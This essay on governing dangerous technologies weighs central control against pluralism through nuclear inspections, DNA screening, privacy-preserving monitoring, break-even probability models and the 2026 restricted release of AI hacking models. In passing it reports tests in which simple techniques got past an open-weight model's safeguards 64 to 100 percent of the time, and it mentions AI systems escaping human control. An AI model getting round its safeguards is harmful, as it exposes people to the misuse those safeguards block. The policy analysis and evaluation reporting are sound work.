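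Inspectors can miss material that a government never declares. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons program partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, in buildings it did not show them. In response, the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced an agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples. Control of nuclear material had to expand to remain effective, but it did not become surveillance of the general public.

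Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Alliances and the cost of a bomb are part of the reason. Sharing peaceful technology also did some harm, since India and Pakistan both received civilian nuclear help and later built weapons.

Nuclear inspections also reveal little to foreign inspectors about a country's army or its other industries, because nuclear plants are few and mostly separate from the rest of the economy. Biology is much harder to inspect. Microbes multiply, so a stolen vial can matter more than a missing ton of equipment. The fermenters that make vaccines can also make weapons, so inspectors would have to examine ordinary drug companies, which have trade secrets to protect.

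A ban can fail when outsiders cannot easily observe what it covers. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, did not stop the Soviet program. Governments negotiated for years to add inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defense secrets.

Synthetic DNA is a more promising target for control. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known pathogens and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. In 2024 the US government announced that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace these rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A rule tied to federal funding also doesn't cover people who use their own money.

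Screening also has to catch dangerous orders. In a 2023 test, researchers at MIT disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team helped improve the software, which then caught most, but not all, of the redesigned toxins. Laboratories can also bypass the suppliers by using machines that make DNA on site. For this reason, Bostrom would prefer that a few monitored companies make the DNA.

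### How monitoring could reveal less

A central body needs information to enforce a ban, but it could also use that information for other purposes. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, describe a way to ease this conflict. A system has structured transparency if it enforces preset rules about who may know what, when they may know it and how they may use it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, because it can indicate whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside.

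Ordinary oversight has three problems. Anyone who receives information can copy it. Useful information also tends to come with irrelevant details. For example, a driver's license that shows a bartender a customer is old enough to drink also shows the customer's address. And an overseer appointed to prevent these abuses knows even more than the people it oversees, and someone has to watch the overseer. Modern cryptography can reduce the last two problems by letting auditors run agreed tests on data they never see, but nothing can completely prevent people from copying information they have seen.

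Nuclear inspectors could use a similar approach to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. In one method, the warhead's owner secretly preloads two identical sets of neutron detectors with the reverse of the pattern that a genuine warhead produces. The inspectors choose at random which set to put behind a warhead they already trust and which to put behind the one they are testing. If both warheads are genuine, the neutrons bring every detector to the same total, and the inspectors see a blank picture. An owner with a fake could prepare one set of detectors to match it, but there is only an even chance that the inspectors will put that set behind the fake. The chance that a fake passes ten rounds is less than one in a thousand.

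Similar methods could help with other controls. SecureDNA, a free screening service, uses cryptography to check DNA orders against a list of hazards without seeing the orders or revealing the list. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) suggests that such tools could let outsiders examine and audit AI systems.

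*Security without Dystopia* applies structured transparency to domestic threats such as bioterrorism. AI systems inside a secure boundary search detailed records for signs of an attack, but can report only specific evidence of a threat. Human investigators can ask a limited number of questions about particular cases. If the evidence is strong, they can get more information, much as they could with a subpoena. Sensitive steps can require several parties to use their keys together.

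A limit on questions makes mass surveillance difficult, but it requires a very accurate AI. Suppose investigators may open 10,000 files a year, and the world has 8,000 people who would carry out a catastrophic attack. If the AI flags all 8,000, it can wrongly flag at most 2,000 of the world's 8.3 billion people, or about one in four million. Bostrom thinks a frightened public might accept a ratio of a hundred innocent people to each plotter, but investigators would then have to open more than 800,000 files.

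Structured transparency also does not settle which rules the system should enforce. Trask and colleagues warn that the people who design an "ideal" flow of information may want something different from the people whose information it is. A government could use perfectly private computation to find promising targets for propaganda. The system also still has to inspect everyone, just as a sniffer dog has to check every bag even though it reveals little about each one.

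### Five ways a partition can fail

**General-purpose technologies have both dangerous and harmless uses.** Between 1978 and 1989, American and Soviet negotiators repeatedly failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted any ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. Inspections might have shown what a spacecraft was for, but armies and businesses relied so heavily on satellites that neither side wanted the other to examine them.

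The best reply is to control one necessary ingredient instead of the whole technology, as the 1946 plan did with uranium. This is harder with AI chips because useful work also depends on them. Buterin's pause would stop a drug company's research, and perhaps a system that detects new diseases, along with the dangerous AI. That might be acceptable for a year in an emergency, but not permanently.

**Finding a small hidden program may require watching everything.** Suppose one of 100,000 laboratories is secretly making a weapon. Inspectors who choose laboratories at random must visit 90,000 of them for a 90 percent chance of finding it. If the weapon requires an ingredient that only 100 laboratories buy, 90 visits give the same chance. The 1946 committee similarly argued that a program running from mine to bomb would be too large to hide.

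The reply therefore fails when a program is small and uses only common materials. In that case, structured transparency can limit what the authorities learn about each person, but the authorities would still need sensors almost everywhere, and a later government could change the rules for using them.

**The power to enforce one ban can be used to enforce others.** Bostrom points out that cameras good enough to prevent physical attacks would also defeat encryption. A system built to stop pathogens would then control computing as well, even if computing favors defense.

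Some powers are easier to confine than others. A body with an army could use it to silence a newspaper, which would be impossible for a body that can only withhold uranium. The 1946 committee wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries and give them only token guards. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have plants on theirs. The plan would have protected countries from the Authority and from one another, but they would have had to enforce the rules themselves.

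Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures also prevent the three bodies from punishing a single user. But they let any one body threaten to stop every industrial AI chip unless it gets its way. The chips could also stop by accident. If each body had a 2 percent chance per year of failing to sign when it should, this would happen in about 6 percent of years.

**The line between dangerous and safe technologies may be in the wrong place.** The Acheson-Lilienthal committee treated denatured plutonium as relatively safe, but in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium, which is denatured in much the same way. Buterin criticizes a proposed California law for a similar reason. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for about $6 million.

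Interested parties may also influence which technologies are classified as dangerous. Established companies benefit if regulators restrict a rival's product, and governments tend to exempt their own armies. The committee's partial answer was to make the Authority a leading research organization that constantly reconsidered where to draw the line. Expertise helps reduce honest mistakes but does less to limit self-interest, so outsiders would need a way to appeal. Wrongly restricting a technology is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing one, because an authority can later release a technology that turns out to be safe but may never recover one that thousands of people already have.

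**Well-defended communities can refuse to comply.** North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A central body can offer goods such as reactor fuel or advanced chips in return for compliance, but this works only while a community needs those goods and cannot make them itself.

The consequences of refusing central control depend on the technology. Another nuclear-armed country makes the world more dangerous, but deterrence may restrain it. With a pathogen that anyone could make, even one refusal could be disastrous. Control therefore has to be nearly universal for such technologies, which are also the ones where it is hardest to confine.

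### When a partition can last

A division between centrally controlled technologies and the rest is most likely to last when the danger depends on something scarce that has no easy substitute, and when inspectors can check it without learning much else. Others must learn of violations early enough to respond. The members must be able to restrain the central body, and to survive if it fails or one of them leaves.

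| Controlled item | Is it scarce? | Can inspectors leave other activities alone? | How long might control last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Yes | Mostly | Decades, judging by the record so far |
| Industrial AI chips | Yes, while few companies can make them | Yes for a pause, but the pause affects every user | Probably a few years |
| Synthetic DNA | Only while most buyers depend on suppliers | Mostly, with private screening | Until buyers can easily make their own |
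| A weapon made from common materials | No | No | Not at all |

Nuclear material comes closest to meeting these conditions, though nine countries have nuclear weapons. AI chips and synthetic DNA meet some of them for now, so controlling them could allow time to develop better defenses. If a technology of the last kind appeared and no defense was possible, a partition would either leave the danger in place or grow into general surveillance.

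Arguing that domains with different offense-defense balances should be governed differently therefore also requires assuming that the dangerous domain contains something people can control separately. The balance does not determine whether it does. Biology may favor attackers more than most domains do, but its tools are small, cheap and useful in ordinary medicine, so it is one of the hardest domains in which to keep central control narrow.

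## What should be chosen before the mature balance is known?

Central control of a single technology is easiest when that technology depends on something scarce. Nobody knows whether technological maturity will bring weapons that need only common materials and that no defense can stop. Governments may have to choose between central and pluralistic security long before they know. They can still ask how likely offense dominance would have to be for central control to be the better choice.

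### Break-even probabilities

The table gives an illustrative example. Its probabilities are invented, and each covers the whole future after the choice.

| Choice | If offense dominates at maturity | If defense dominates at maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic security | 80% chance of catastrophe | 5% chance of catastrophe |
| Central control | 10% chance of catastrophe, 20% chance of permanent tyranny | The same |

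Let q be the probability that offense dominates. Count a catastrophe as a loss of 1 and a permanent tyranny as a loss of t. Pluralism then has an expected loss of 0.8q + 0.05(1 − q), and central control has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.2t. They are equal when

q = (0.05 + 0.2t) / 0.75

If tyranny is as bad as catastrophe (t = 1), central control is better when offense dominance is more than 1/3 likely. If tyranny is half as bad, that threshold falls to 1/5. If tyranny is more than 3.5 times as bad, pluralism is better even when offense is certain to dominate. Judging tyranny to be that much worse is reasonable if "catastrophe" means Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of humanity dead, since the survivors might recover within a few generations, but it is much harder to defend if catastrophe means extinction.

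The next table shows how the break-even probability of 33 percent moves when one input changes and tyranny still counts as badly as catastrophe.

| Input | Break-even if the input is halved | Break-even if it is doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe under pluralism if offense dominates (80%) | 71% | 26% (input raised to 100%) |
| Catastrophe under pluralism if defense dominates (5%) | 35% | 29% |
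| Catastrophe under central control (10%) | 27% | 47% |
| Tyranny under central control (20%) | 20% | 60% |

The result depends much more on how deadly offense dominance would be for independent communities, and on how likely a central authority is to become a tyranny, than on how safe a defense-dominant world would be, which hardly affects it. Two people who both think offense dominance is 40 percent likely should choose differently if one puts the risk of tyranny at 20 percent and the other at 40 percent.

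The example also assumes that pluralism has no tyranny, even though strong defenses can protect local tyrants. If a defense-dominant world would leave an average of 10 percent of people under permanent tyranny, the break-even probability falls from 33 to 23 percent.

### What waiting is worth

A society can postpone its final choice. It could stay pluralistic for ten years, look for evidence, and centralize later if the evidence pointed to offense dominance.

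At a 40 percent probability of offense dominance, choosing now gives an expected loss of 0.35 for pluralism and 0.30 for central control. If the society would know the answer for certain in ten years, it could then centralize only in the offense-dominant case. Its expected loss would be 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.15. Waiting would beat centralizing at once as long as the extra chance of catastrophe during those ten years was below about 18 percent. Less reliable evidence makes waiting less attractive:

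| How often the evidence will be right | Highest risk worth running during the wait |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| 80% of the time | 10% |
| 60% of the time | 1% |
| 50% of the time | None |

A common rule for decisions under uncertainty is to prefer the option that people can undo. Pluralism seems easier to undo than world government, because independent countries can unite later, while a captured world government may never let its members leave. But a catastrophe under pluralism could cause extinction, and communities that have become impregnable may refuse to unite. A central authority that its members could reliably dissolve would also keep both options open until the mature balance is known. The choice for the next ten years would then depend on whether catastrophe under pluralism was more or less likely than capture of the authority.

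### Building surveillance before a crisis

A society that waits may also be unable to build central control in time. Bostrom argues this separately for global governance and for policing.

International agreements are slow because governments have to understand the problem, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. By the time the last country is ready to join, one that agreed earlier may have changed its mind. Bostrom adds that countries might need to act before the danger was plain to everyone, because a public explanation would reveal how to make the weapon.

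A system like the High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable, and winning political support would take more time. Bostrom considers building it early and keeping it on standby because the need for it could arise within days. In his example, a leading laboratory published a paper last week, and a blogger is now explaining how anyone could use the result for mass destruction.

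A warning of only hours or days is the unfavorable case. If a skilled person needed six months to make the weapon, the police would have six months to find the first attackers. That would still be too little time to build a surveillance system from nothing. A standby system would also have to work on its first day, and its operators could hardly be sure it would without testing it on real people. Some surveillance would therefore probably begin long before any emergency.

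Whether a standby system for containing dangerous discoveries is worth the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism" depends on how much risk it would prevent and how much it would add. Suppose there is a 0.2 percent chance each year of a discovery that governments must contain within days, and the system would succeed half the time. It would then prevent a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, and would be worth keeping only if it added less than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of an equally bad tyranny.

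Bostrom's reply that a calm start may be safer than a panicked one also depends on the probabilities. If a system begun in panic has a 40 percent chance of ending in tyranny and one begun calmly has a 10 percent chance, the calm start is safer if the chance of a crisis that would trigger the panicked version exceeds 25 percent. But this assumes that safeguards written in calm times survive the crisis. If a frightened government would take over the existing system and remove them, raising the risk to 40 percent, building early would never be safer than waiting.

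Policy can be erratic when a government has not prepared. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how the US government reacted to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found large numbers of software flaws. In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

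Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if civilian agencies are unprepared for the next such model, intelligence agencies or the military, which prefer secrecy and central control, may take over. This supports the general idea behind Bostrom's reply, that preparing early can prevent a worse reaction later, but not standby surveillance in particular. They recommend testing AI models, screening DNA orders, monitoring for diseases and stockpiling protective equipment, none of which requires cameras in people's homes.

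### Using the gap before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposed a way to prepare without permanent control. Her proposal starts from two trends. Training the best AI model keeps getting more expensive, but once a model can do something, the cost of matching that ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years.

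Controls on the most advanced models can therefore focus on a few enormous clusters, but controls on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, have to cover more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear bombs needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

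Toner would instead treat the period before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defenses against it. Defenses against cyberattacks could include helping power companies improve their security and planning how to recover from large attacks. For biological threats, they could include stockpiles of masks, better disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many viruses.

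Developers can lengthen a buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which delays the spread of an ability. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Defenses built during a buffer reduce the risk of waiting, and they remain useful if a society later decides to centralize.

Toner concedes that buffers may be too short if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive at once. The proposal is about people who misuse AI, and she is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

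### Restricted access to AI models in 2026

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April was a large test of this idea. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would eventually need such tools to defend themselves.

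A comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, arrived sooner than that. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, after holding back the weights for two weeks of testing with selected security partners (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). In tests for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

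Other measurements suggest that a gap of about half a year is typical:

- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with the best closed ones, which users can reach only through their developers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a different index and placed GLM-5.3 at the level that closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.
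- AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model available since November matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks.

Whether half a year is long enough depends on what defenders have to do. If they fix 40 percent of the remaining flaws each month, only 8 percent are left after five months. If they fix 10 percent a month, 59 percent are left. A defense that takes five years to build, as a new kind of vaccine might, would be one-twelfth finished by then. Leicht and Phillips-Robins similarly write that a few weeks might be enough for a company that controls its own software, but that biological defenses have long lead times.

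Fixing flaws can also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the AI model GLM-5.3 a set of fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but had not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws from the fixes and built an attack that could read a visitor's files as soon as a web page loaded. The attack worked against six recent versions of Firefox. A head start in finding flaws is therefore worth much less if defenders publish the fixes before users can install them.

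*Did the restriction help?* Nathan Lambert, who writes about open AI models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been freely available in April. Lambert's evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A wave of serious flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by the argument, but was nervous about it and accepted that "fine" understated the expensive work ahead.

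GLM-5.3 is weak evidence about what would have happened in April, because by August defenders had spent months repairing software with Mythos Preview's help. The absence of a disaster could mean that the restriction worked or that it was never necessary. To tell which, researchers would have to find out how many of the flaws repaired in those months could have been exploited by an attacker.

The restriction also disadvantaged defenders outside the program. Saxe objected in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that it kept the best model from people who needed it, even though that model ran on private servers where staff could watch for misuse. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made a similar complaint on behalf of small security teams. Critics replied that safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download a model.

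In August Anthropic tried a compromise in which customers could have Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code and suggest repairs, but could not give the model their own instructions (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). This spreads the benefits more widely while keeping the model's ability to attack under control, though one company is still in charge of that ability.

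A column in Lawfare argues that the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors is unwinnable, and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That view is compatible with a short delay, which Toner favors, but not with a permanent restriction. Governments can also reverse a delay if it proves pointless, as the United States did within weeks, but nobody can recall published weights.

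Closed models keep gaining abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models with their safeguards off that broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed attempt. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one with this ability may arrive by the middle of 2027, when many defenders will still be repairing flaws that the 2026 models found.

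Biology is the harder case. In 2025, Toner thought AI models were already so close to helping novices make known pathogens that preparation should begin. Early warning is of little use if nobody acts on it, and the US government has since missed its own deadline for revising its DNA screening rules.

### Controls that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. It suits powers granted for a temporary danger, because they expire without a vote to repeal them.

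Expiry clauses have a mixed record. In October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which had 16 surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly renewed another, which the National Security Agency had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, until that provision lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the act passed.

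Expiry can also come too soon. Suppose a law needs renewal every five years, and legislators have a 95 percent chance of renewing it each time while the danger remains. Over ten renewals, there is a 40 percent chance that the law lapses at least once. If the danger has passed and the chance of renewal is 80 percent each time, there is an 11 percent chance that the law survives all ten. A 40 percent risk of lapse is far too high if a single lapse could let a weapon end civilization, but both risks may be acceptable for a temporary restriction on AI models.

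The equipment also stays in place after a law expires, and a government that has captured the legislature can renew the law. A stronger clause would require officials to dismantle the system on the expiry date, or to build it from parts that stop working without renewed approval, like the chips in Buterin's hardware pause.

### Mapping technologies in advance

Ten years of waiting would be more valuable if people could learn about mature technology without first inventing it. The map of technologies that Ćirković proposes could help them do so. He compares drawing the map to repairing a car. An owner who sees tens of thousands of parts may despair, but a mechanic needs only a rough idea of what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail.

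One way to estimate the mature balance is exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. It provides more direct evidence than the history of weapons because it concerns the limits of technology. For example, researchers could study whether affordable air filters could stop every particle able to carry a pathogen of any kind.

Ćirković anticipates the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map. He replies that experts have often declared things impossible that later became routine. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. But these examples also count against the map, because its makers would have to judge what is possible, and eminent people have misjudged that before. They would probably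 find some dangerous technologies and miss others, so a map without black balls would be only mild evidence that none exist.

### How much current evidence shows about maturity

Bayes' rule is a way to estimate how much an observation should change the probability that offense dominates. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of the observation if offense dominates and divided by its probability if defense dominates.

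Society kept working for months after a powerful hacking model became freely available. Suppose this was 90 percent likely if defense dominates at maturity and 70 percent likely if offense does. A 40 percent probability of offense dominance then falls to 34 percent. RAND's finding that biology currently favors attackers is evidence for offense dominance. If that finding was 80 percent likely in a world where offense dominates at maturity and 60 percent likely otherwise, the probability rises to 41 percent. These likelihoods are guesses, but both observations are weak evidence because today's attackers and defenders are using tools that a mature civilization would have replaced.

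Results about what is possible in principle are more informative. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, far fewer than a browser, and the proof doesn't cover faulty hardware or careless users. Still, the proof shows that some useful software can be free of the kinds of errors that AI models are now finding by the thousands. There is no comparable result for biology. A sealed suit with its own air supply stops any airborne virus, but nobody has shown that billions of people could be protected that well and still live normal lives.

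An offensive advantage is also likely to be easier to prove than a defensive one. A single working weapon could prove it, while confidence in defense would require ruling out every weapon that anyone might build. A society that waits may therefore get conclusive evidence that offense has the advantage, perhaps too late to act on it, but it should not expect conclusive evidence that defense does. If it stays pluralistic, it will have to rely on a judgment that defense will probably hold.
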